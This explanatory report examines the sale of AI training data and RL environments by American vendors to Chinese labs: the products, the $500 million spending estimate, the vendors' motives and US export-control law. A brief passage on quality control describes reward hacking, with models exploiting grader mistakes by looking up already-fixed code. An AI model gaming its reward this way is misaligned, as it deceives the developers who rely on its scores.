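# Sales of American AI training data to Chinese labs: the size of the trade and the arguments over restricting it

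## What AI labs buy from data vendors

Data vendors hire people to make training material for AI developers. The best known are American, among them Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI, and most of their revenue comes from American labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The material ranges from sample answers written by lawyers and doctors to simulated offices in which an AI system can practise a job. Several of the vendors also sell to Chinese labs. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites reporting that six Chinese labs together spend over $500 million a year with US vendors, and argues that Washington should stop the sales. Most training data made for AI labs appears to need no US licence to go to China, unlike advanced chips.

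### Why scraped text stopped being enough

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it copied from the web. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model grammar, facts and a rough knowledge of most subjects. Developers then teach it to follow instructions, reason and do tasks, which is called post-training. Labs could collect most of their pre-training text from what people had already written, but much of what they want for post-training was never written down. An accountant may publish a finished report, but not the partly contradictory invoices behind it or the list of things a senior colleague would check before signing.

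The data industry changed along with this need, moving from large labelled datasets towards post-training services, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. The strongest demand now comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training and RL, and say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all grew out of one base model, GPT-4o. Their account is an outside reconstruction, but it helps explain why labs began to spend heavily on tasks for models to practise on.

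Software is the one field where a lab can still collect a lot of practice material from public sources, because code repositories record bugs, fixes and the automated tests that distinguish them. Even so, few of these records become usable tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe one pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, under 5%. Law, medicine and accounting have no comparable public store, so people have to build the tasks by hand.

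### The main products

An expert demonstration is an answer written by a specialist. A tax lawyer, for example, receives a question and writes a good answer, often with the reasoning spelled out. The lab then trains its model to imitate the answer, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

In a preference comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The lab uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then uses its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. This works for qualities like tone and helpfulness that have no answer key, but less well where a wrong answer can look convincing to the person choosing.

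A rubric is a list of grading criteria, usually written by an expert, for answers that no program can check. A good criterion covers one fact or judgment, so that two graders would mark it the same way. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, though some startups are trying to get models to write them.

An RL environment is simulated software, or a whole simulated workplace, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The fullest public account of this market comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research institute Epoch AI. They define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine their effects, and a task as a prompt plus a grader. One example is a copy of the Airbnb website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates.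 Another is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the financial data system, where the model must calculate five-year growth rates for a list of companies. Copied applications like these can have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

The grader, or verifier, is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a set of tests for code, while for a legal memo it is usually a second language model that checks the memo against an expert's rubric.

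Labs can also use environments to produce demonstrations by training one model to imitate another's successful runs. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer this to RL, because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

### One accounting task, step by step

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) includes a task from a benchmark that Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp. The benchmark is meant for measuring models, but a training task has the same parts.

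The simulated workplace is a small law firm closing its books for December. The tasks draw on 90 files: 46 PDFs, 34 spreadsheets and 10 records from accounting software. The model can use 91 tools to search, read, calculate and edit. The designers planted contradictions in the files and kept a list of them.

The task concerns costs that the firm pays on a client's behalf and expects to recover. The client owes the firm this money, so the firm should record it as an asset, not an expense. The model gets a short paragraph of instructions, with no list of files, and must reconcile the ledger of these advances with the firm's main accounts and find any costs in the wrong category. The planted error is $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees that the firm booked as an expense. The model has to find, on its own, the addendum that authorises the firm to recover the money.

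The experts' rubric for this task has 24 pass-or-fail criteria. One requires the answer to identify the outside lawyers' fees as wrongly classified, and another requires the exact total, $23,500.00.

Benchek and colleagues reproduce one attempt, by Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1. Over 19 turns and 41 tool calls, the model opened the ledger, compared balances and traced several payments correctly. It found that the account for client advances stood at zero in both sets of records and treated this as evidence that nothing was wrong. Without ever opening the addendum, it reported that the books needed no dollar adjustment. It did catch a minor labelling error worth $2,950.

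The verifier here is another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It reads the prompt, a single criterion and the final answer, but not the steps that led to the answer, and returns "met" or "not met". It agreed with the majority verdict of three human experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. It marked this attempt as meeting 11 of 24 criteria, or 45.8%.

A benchmark only scores the model's work, while training uses the scores to change the model. The lab has the model try the same task repeatedly and compares the results. If four attempts meet 4, 7, 11 and 18 criteria, the average is 10. A widely used algorithm called GRPO takes each attempt's distance from that average, here −6, −3, +1 and +8, and usually scales it by how spread out the scores are. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the words and tool calls in the +8 attempt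 become more likely and those in the −6 attempt less likely. If the best attempt was the one that opened the addendum, the model becomes a little more likely to open addenda. The algorithm also rewards every irrelevant step in that attempt, so it takes many attempts at many tasks to reinforce useful habits over accidental ones.

If all the attempts score the same, every distance is zero and the model learns nothing, so labs pay partly for tasks of the right difficulty. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of tries. Detailed rubrics help with hard tasks because they reward partial progress; under all-or-nothing grading, the four attempts above would all have scored zero.

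### The labour in a suite

Mercor's best-documented project is an earlier suite covering investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, built it. They worked in teams, took roles such as partner or associate, and spent five to ten days on each project, with one of them playing the client. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks, and the resulting files became a simulated workplace. The suite has 33 of these workplaces, with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote tasks that could be done only with those files, testing them on leading models as they went, and added a rubric and a perfect answer for each task.

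The result was 480 tasks, fewer than two per professional. Some of the effort went into having experts do 96 tasks from scratch that they had not seen before, which took an average of 1.37 hours each. This check revealed a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or supporting data of one task in ten.

To recruit people for an earlier benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), Mercor began with a 30- to 45-minute interview. Candidates who did well took a paid one- to two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics, and Mercor dropped weak performers as the work went on.

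### Ordering, testing and reordering

Labs organise their buying differently. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a startup's first customer, and requires most vendors to use its technical format. They think OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more, and is building its own team to hire experts directly. At Google, separate research teams do much of the buying. The Information, a technology news site, likewise reports that individual researchers at some labs make their own deals, while OpenAI has a central data team that handles vendors.

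A lab usually places an order after finding a weakness in its model. If the model mishandles spreadsheets or loses track of long legal files, the lab commissions tasks that require that skill. The vendor recruits experts, builds or adapts the software and sends a batch of tasks. The lab trains the model on them and looks at what it still gets wrong. Dagher describes labs then coming back for new workplaces, better grading or different experts.

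A careful buyer tests training data before using much computing power on it. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes such a test on Mercor's own data. Each simulated company comes as a packaged file, and the buyer's machines start a fresh, isolated copy of it for every attempt. The engineers first ran a model on the tasks without training it on them, and read the transcripts. They found that a PowerPoint tool returned an empty response even when it had worked, and that a PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing faults like these, along with making some changes to the software that steers the model, raised the average score of the smaller of two models from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training. The engineers then trained on just 32 tasks, reasoning that a model that could not learn these would gain nothing from a full run. The model had trouble learning tasks graded by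 comparing files before and after an attempt, because the comparison tool was faulty. Once the engineers replaced the tool, the model could learn those tasks.

Prices vary a great deal, and the public figures rest on a few people's recollections.

| Item | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat system | About $300,000 | One interviewee of Barber and Denain |
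| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Exclusive sale | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two startup founders, independently |
| Whole contract | $300,000 to $500,000; often seven figures a quarter | A lab researcher; a startup founder |

At these prices, the tasks can cost as much as the software they run in. For example, 300 tasks at $1,000 each cost as much as the Slack copy. The computing power used to train on a task may cost even more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Mechanize, a startup that builds coding environments. A lab that saves $1,000 by buying a bad task can therefore lose more than that by training on it.

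Quality control is hard partly because models exploit mistakes in grading to earn high scores without doing the work, which people in the trade call reward hacking. In a coding environment, for instance, a model may look up a later version of the program in which the bug is already fixed. Closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Another problem is that contractors paid to write expert answers can have a chatbot write them. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, and that the main limit on growth is managing them while maintaining quality. Many of those interviewees sell quality control and may overstate the problem, but researchers on the buying side made the same complaint. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, a former Google researcher, telling vendors that broken environments "will make our models worse".

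### Custom and off-the-shelf data

Custom data is training material made to one buyer's specification. Off-the-shelf data is a finished dataset or environment that the vendor can sell to several buyers. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data*, a sales page, advertises more than 50,000 finished tasks, with same-day samples and "No custom pipeline, no 6-month wait". The catalogue includes training tasks in the same form as both suites described above. Mercor says these are the same datasets the world's top AI labs use.

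An off-the-shelf sale transfers an existing file, which the vendor can sell to a second buyer at very little extra cost. A custom order takes weeks or months of experts' time, draws on the vendor's knowledge of how to run such projects, and shows the vendor where the buyer's model is weak. Labs care about what they reveal this way. When Meta took over much of Scale AI, several labs mostly stopped using the company, which Kourabi and Patel attribute to fear that Meta would see what data they were requesting.

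Some purchases are part catalogue item and part custom project. Mercor, for example, offers to extend many of its finished datasets to suit a customer. Vendors can also sell a finished environment exclusively to one lab, and many small environment companies sell only on exclusive terms.

### The vendors and the Chinese labs

Four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, according to one industry count that Dagher cites. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups selling environments at the start of 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

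Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, recruits professionals to work on data for AI labs. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. It had also bought Deeptune, a startup that had copied hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of the half-year total came from companies that develop foundation models. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) points out that these are gross figures. Roughly two thirds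 of the revenue goes to the contractors, which leaves Mercor about $200 million of the half-year total. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year, with Chinese model developers among the clients it hopes to win.

Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020 and built without outside investors, is the other very large vendor. Its revenue is less certain. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, while Kourabi and Patel put its annual revenue rate closer to $1 billion in January 2026.

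Scale AI led the field, with more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, until its deal with Meta. It has since lost much of its work for other labs. Turing supplies human-made data and copies of websites and applications. Handshake began as a job-matching service and now recruits experts for AI labs. AfterQuery, a younger startup, sells expert-written data.

In China, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) makes the GLM models. Kourabi and Patel named both labs as likely customers of Surge. DeepSeek makes the V-series models, one of which graded the accounting task above. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. ByteDance, best known for TikTok, makes the Doubao models, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes Hunyuan. MiniMax is a smaller independent lab in Shanghai.

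## How much Chinese labs spend with American vendors

Two entrepreneurs in the data business told Anna Tong of Forbes that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. They got the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Tong's investigation was published on 5 August 2026. Three months later ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published a second investigation, which connected nine vendors with Chinese labs. Most other accounts of the trade repeat one of these two investigations.

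### What Forbes found

The $500 million figure is an estimate rather than a total taken from invoices. *The $500M Side Door*, a retelling of the investigation in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, describes the executives' figures as estimates of the size of the market. An executive at Tencent may know what Tencent pays, but has to guess at Alibaba's or Moonshot's spending from what vendors and former colleagues let slip. The two entrepreneurs may have heard the number from the same people, in which case they count as one source. They also work in the business, which gives them some reason to be optimistic about the market. Even if everyone was honest, the number could easily be off by half.

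The figure is also broad, covering data labeling from simple preference comparisons to whole simulated workplaces, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

The investigation also reports that sales staff from the large American vendors went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers, and found Chinese labs there with lists of what they wanted to buy. Tencent had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. The request is good evidence of what Tencent wanted in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't show that any vendor agreed to supply it.

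Forbes also reported on individual vendors, in varying detail.

| Vendor | Reported business with Chinese labs | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Told Forbes it does not disclose customers |
| Mercor | About 2% of second-quarter revenue; has hired an engagement manager for the region | Declined to comment to Forbes |
| Surge AI | Chief executive Edwin Chen has travelled to China to meet lab executives | Told Forbes it does not disclose customers |
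| Turing | Has done business with Chinese labs; no amount given | Did not reply to the New York Post |

Only the first two rows contain amounts that can be included in a total. Chen's travels show that Surge was interested in Chinese customers, and Kourabi and Patel separately believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, but neither account includes a sales figure. According to Roko's Basilisk, none of the three companies that answered Forbes denied working with Chinese labs.

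Secondhand accounts differ on who Mercor's customers are. According to EconoTimes, Forbes described communications suggesting purchases by an Alibaba employee but did not identify what the employee bought. Roko's Basilisk writes that the reporting placed Mercor in Tencent's supply chain. Both may be true, since a vendor of Mercor's size is unlikely to have only one Chinese customer.

The New York Post brought the story to a wider audience on 30 August. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) named Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing and reported that none had answered the newspaper's questions. The article's $500 million figure comes from Forbes, so it is not an independent estimate.

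### What ChinaTalk added

ChinaTalk published an investigation on 11 November. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold RL environments for software engineering to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier pointed to the same two companies but could not say what was sold. Mercor's dealings with Alibaba are therefore the best-documented part of the trade, although the price and the number of environments remain unknown.

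Besides the four vendors in the table, ChinaTalk named Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. It warned that the type of work and the evidence varied by company, and that being listed does not mean a company sold environments. Some of the nine may have done much simpler work.

ChinaTalk also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or criminal uses as well as civilian ones. It did not establish that any of the reported sales covered those fields, and it cautioned that coding tasks alone do not enable a model to mount cyberattacks. Tencent's list in Seoul did ask for cybersecurity data, but there is no public evidence yet that an American vendor delivered any.

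### Adding up the vendors

If Chinese labs spend $500 million a year with American vendors, the money should appear in the vendors' revenue, which can be checked for two of them.

Mercor's Chinese business was worth roughly $25 million to $40 million a year. The upper figure is 2% of Mercor's revenue in June 2026, which was running at $2 billion a year. It is probably a little high, because the 2% refers to the whole second quarter and Mercor was growing fast, so April and May were presumably smaller months than June. The lower figure comes from the $614 million in revenue that 茄子 reports for the half-year. If the second quarter brought in more than the first, it brought in at least $307 million. Two percent of that is about $6 million, or $25 million over a year.

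AfterQuery adds at least $50 million, bringing the total to between $75 million and $90 million. The remaining $400 million or more, over four fifths of the estimate, would have to come from AfterQuery sales above the reported minimum and from vendors with no published figure for sales to China.

Surge is the obvious candidate for the missing $400 million. Its revenue had passed $1 billion a year by mid-2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Moreau puts it at $1.4 billion for the whole of 2025. On those figures, Surge would need to earn between 29% and 40% of its revenue in China to account for the full $400 million. That seems a lot for a company that sells mainly to American labs, even allowing for growth since then. If half the money went to Surge, its Chinese share would be a more believable 14% to 20%, but Turing and the smaller companies would have to account for the other $200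 million.

Contract sizes are another check on the $500 million figure. If all nine vendors sold to all six labs, that total would average about $9 million a year for each of the 54 pairs. This is within the normal range, since contracts for environments often run to seven figures a quarter. But it is unlikely that every vendor sells to every lab, so the total implies some accounts much larger than $9 million, or many sellers that neither investigation named.

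Prices inside China suggest how many orders it would take to reach $500 million a year. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a long report on the Chinese data business, cites several people in the industry who say that a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $450), and a recording of a complete office task for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). Single orders of 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, have become normal. At that size, $500 million would mean about 335 orders a year, or about one a week from each of the six labs. That rate is high but plausible for companies with several research teams buying at once. These prices are for suppliers in general, though, and American vendors may well charge more.

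There is also evidence that Chinese labs prefer to do this work themselves. In the blog post *The data industry is still immature*, tomwong001 reports that Chinese labs find the quality of outside data rather poor and usually think it better to build environments in-house. Their researchers spend a lot of time making environments by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have internal annotation teams to help. This does not rule out $500 million of outside purchases, which would average $83 million per lab, but it makes the figure harder to accept for ByteDance, whose executives were among those who supplied it.

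Spending may also have changed since August. 硅星人 reported in November that model developers have become stricter buyers. They now calculate the return on a purchase and run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset to see how much the data contributed. Some have blacklisted suppliers after finding that their data was a mess.

The $500 million may also include spending with vendors that aren't American. The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* is about Appen, which is Australian. If the executives at Tencent and ByteDance had all foreign suppliers in mind, part of that money goes to companies that a US rule might not reach.

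All of this evidence is easily consistent with sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The total might be $500 million, but that would require large sales that nobody has yet documented.

### Mercor's two figures

On 4 December 2026, Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but gave a lower figure for their share of its revenue, less than 1%, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He was answering public criticism from the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI.

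Chinese sales can have made up about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the spring and less than 1% in December. If those sales stayed level in dollars, their share would halve once Mercor's total revenue doubled. Second-quarter revenue averaged an annual rate of between $1.2 billion and $2 billion, so the rate would now have to be above $2.4 billion at least, and perhaps above $4 billion. Mercor had told investors to expect a rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, so growth alone could explain the change only if second-quarter revenue was near the bottom of its possible range.

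Otherwise, either Mercor's Chinese sales have fallen or the two figures measure different things. One might cover a single quarter and the other a full year, or only one might include sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A journalist reported the 2% figure, while Foody published the 1% figure himself during a dispute in which a small number was useful. Neither figure comes with a published breakdown.

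Less than 1% of $2.8 billion is less than $28 million a year. Using this figure for Mercor leaves slightly more of the $500 million unexplained.

### The total beside other budgets

American labs spend far more. In 2025 Anthropic was reportedly considering spending over $1 billion on RL environments, according to *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*. tomwong001 puts the actual annual totals at Anthropic and OpenAI in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at that level, a single American lab may have spent as much on environments as six Chinese labs together are now said to spend on all types of data from US vendors.

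According to Mercor's accounts, model developers provided 91% of its revenue, or about $1.8 billion a year at June's rate. Very little of that came from China, so Mercor alone was collecting more than three times as much from model developers elsewhere as all Chinese labs were estimated to spend with American vendors.

In late 2025, Micro1 founder Ali Ansari estimated the entire market at $10 billion to $15 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. By that estimate, Chinese labs account for 3% to 5% of the market. Ansari was promoting his company at the time and expected the market to reach nearly $100 billion within two years, so he may have overstated its size, and the true share may be higher.

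The sum is also small compared with Chinese AI spending. *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and $500 million is about a third of one percent of that. It is a larger share of what Chinese models earn. Rhodium puts their combined annual recurring revenue at about $10.7 billion, so the labs would be spending nearly 5% of it with American data vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic together report roughly ten times that revenue. The same share of theirs would be about $5 billion, which is roughly comparable to what Mercor and Surge take in.

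Chinese data companies are still small. Osawa describes one that reached a $1 billion valuation with only $30 million in orders (*Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*). AfterQuery alone reportedly takes in more than $30 million from Chinese customers.

These ratios don't measure how much the data matters. A lab that spends $100 million on chips and $1 million on data may still depend on the data.

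### Why vendors sell to Chinese labs

The large vendors depend on very few customers. Mercor's 91% comes from a few labs, so losing one hurts the company. On 30 March 2026 a hacking group said it had stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes how Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly for fear that the breach had exposed how labs develop their models. The work had not resumed nearly four months later, according to 茄子.

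Labs can also leave a vendor for ordinary commercial reasons. Palazzolo argues in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that data startups seem to lack any lasting advantage over one another. A large lab can also hire experts directly. The risk of losing customers makes a half-dozen well-funded buyers in China attractive to a vendor. Mercor is also looking for new customers elsewhere. It expects AI startups and large companies outside AI to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi as a customer.

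The second reason is the cost of the work. Kannegieter puts Mercor's payments to contractors at over $1.5 million a day in the spring, and the company has since grown. After paying its contractors, Mercor had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 27% last year, but it still has to pay staff and other running costs out of this. Computing has become one of the bigger expenses because vendors now use leading AI models to generate data and to grade other models' attempts. According to Lawfare, Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, than on its employees.

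Off-the-shelf data improves these margins. If a vendor pays experts $1 million to build a dataset and sells it to one lab for $1.5 million, it keeps $500,000, a margin of 33%. Selling a copy to a second lab at half price raises revenue to $2.25 million and the margin to 56%, because the cost hardly changes. A third sale, also at half price, raises the margin to 67%. Mercor told investors that it expects its overall gross margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030 as it grows and its mix of business changes. Reselling finished data would be one way to increase it.

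However, an exclusive sale brings four to five times the ordinary price, so a vendor that keeps the right to resell a dataset needs about five buyers to earn more than it would from one exclusive sale. Only a handful of American labs buy at this scale. The six large Chinese labs roughly double the number of possible customers, which makes building datasets for resale more worthwhile.

Finished data also suits the buyers. Forbes reported that it may save Chinese labs time testing different approaches to training. According to ChinaTalk, vendors may adapt or reuse environments, so a Chinese customer may be buying a modified version of an existing one.

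Roko's Basilisk goes further and argues that Chinese sales are "holding up part of the business", so that only a rule could end them. The figures for Mercor do not support this. Mercor could give up 1% or 2% of its revenue without much trouble, and its growth would make up for the loss within weeks. The argument may hold for AfterQuery, a younger company with a larger reported Chinese business. Small vendors have the most to gain from these customers, and their finances are the least public.

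### Scale AI's withdrawal and Mercor's expansion

In 2024 Scale AI, a large vendor, turned down a deal with ByteDance on national security grounds, while its rivals kept selling to Chinese labs.

The cost to Scale of refusing ByteDance is unclear. The value of the deal is not public, and SiliconANGLE puts Scale's sales for that year at $870 million, while other accounts give $1.4 billion. Scale later lost customers, but this followed Meta's $14.3 billion investment in 2025, not the refusal. Its example shows that a vendor can refuse a Chinese customer and remain one of the largest companies in the field, at least for a year. However, one company's refusal has limited effect, since ByteDance could take its order elsewhere.

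Mercor, by contrast, is expanding in Asia. Besides hiring its regional manager, it is preparing the Asian office that two people with knowledge of the plan told The Information about. The office would serve other Asian customers as well as Chinese ones, so the plan does not contradict Foody's statement that China brings in under 1%. But it suggests that Mercor expected that share to grow, at least when it made the plan.

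### Vendors that also work for the US government

Some of the same companies have American government customers. Roko's Basilisk reports that Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force among its clients. The contracts were small, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article from a Shanghai news site that is critical of the American campaign against the sales. Mercor told its staff in late July 2026 that it had won a federal contract, days before Forbes reported on its Chinese business.

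Nothing in these reports suggests that a vendor passed government material to a Chinese lab. The overlap gives Washington some influence as a customer, and Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, wants vendors to choose between government work and work for Chinese labs. Giving up China would cost Mercor 1% or 2% of its revenue and AfterQuery at least $50 million a year.

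## What American law restricts and what it leaves open

No federal law makes data vendors choose between American government contracts and Chinese customers, though McCaul would like one to. A vendor can usually send Alibaba a finished set of tasks without government permission, whereas Nvidia cannot sell Alibaba its best chips. But export rules cover part of the trade when the buyer is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and a Justice Department rule covers large datasets about real Americans.

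### Chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is and who is buying it. A Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in another country. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the requirement applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

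Nvidia's Blackwell chips are off limits to Chinese companies, but the rules for the previous generation are looser. Until January 2026 BIS presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200. It now decides case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter has to certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and check who will use them, including remotely. In an April report, the House Select Committee on the CCP cited estimates that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI companies. It also noted that Chinese companies can lawfully buy weaker chips, such as the L20, that fall just below the limits.

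Until November, Chinese labs could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. The Select Committee describes reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company.

BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a licence.

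The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H200s reach the threshold. The chips ByteDance was reportedly using in Malaysia would exceed the threshold roughly a hundredfold. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,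 but excludes American companies there.

Congress may tighten the controls further through three export-control bills, none of which is about training data. The House text of the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December and includes all three. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act aims to stop chips from being diverted after they are sold, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines and their servicing.

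### Software and know-how

The EAR apply to "items", which include physical goods, software and technology, and they reach any item that is in the United States or of American origin. Software means programs, or sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out. Technology means information, such as a blueprint, specification or manual, that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer can export technology in an email or a conversation.

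Published material is exempt, but only if the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Off-the-shelf training data probably doesn't qualify. A vendor may offer the same dataset to every lab, but it will normally forbid buyers to share the files, to protect its future sales.

Most items covered by the EAR still don't need a licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and classes the rest as EAR99, which exporters can send to most Chinese companies without a licence. Ordinary business software is EAR99, so a simulated workplace chat system or accounting package would normally be EAR99 too.

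In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) points out that some datasets may come to contain export-controlled know-how as models need more advanced material. Expert answers about how to manufacture advanced chips are a plausible example. BIS also controls certain tools for creating or delivering "intrusion software", programs that defeat a computer's defences. Some of the cybersecurity data that Tencent asked for in Seoul might therefore need a licence, depending on what came with the tasks.

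### Expert help and model weights

BIS has also restricted what Americans may do for foreign companies. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at plants in China. The requirement applied even if every machine and document involved came from outside the United States, and American engineers soon stopped working at several Chinese companies. A year later BIS refined the limits to avoid unintended effects, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

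These limits are a precedent for controlling expertise, but the law behind them is fairly narrow. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce regulate Americans' activities related to weapons of mass destruction, missiles, certain foreign security services and a few similar subjects. BIS justified the 2022 limits by arguing that advanced chips help China design such weapons.

One existing rule could apply to some data vendors. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that Americans may need a licence for services that help train an AI model for a Chinese company if they know the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A vendor that writes accounting tasks for Alibaba's general-purpose model has no such knowledge. In August 2026, lawmakers from both parties asked the administration to bar Americans from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence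 and security agencies as well, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). That ban would not affect a vendor working for an ordinary commercial lab.

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on model weights, which are the product of training, but not on the data used in training. The control applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for weights.

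### Would Zhipu need a licence for an RL environment?

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Exporters need a licence to send Zhipu anything covered by the EAR, including EAR99 items that they could send to most other Chinese companies without one. Officials refuse these licence applications by default.

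Under the text of the rules, an American vendor fairly clearly needs a licence to deliver an RL environment to Zhipu as code. The environment contains a working application and usually a grading program, both of which are software that the vendor made in the United States and hasn't published. Sending them to China is an export. It makes no difference that the application only imitates an ordinary office tool. Mercor's environments, which run on the buyer's own machines, appear to fit this description.

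A vendor could argue that it needs no licence if it keeps the environment on an American server and lets Zhipu's model connect to it over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS has historically not treated remote use of software as an export, provided the foreign user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows this exception for computing power, but Wiley does not think it entirely overturns the older position. Hosting is technically possible, though the vendor would have to run thousands of copies of the environment for Zhipu during training, which would cost more than sending a file.

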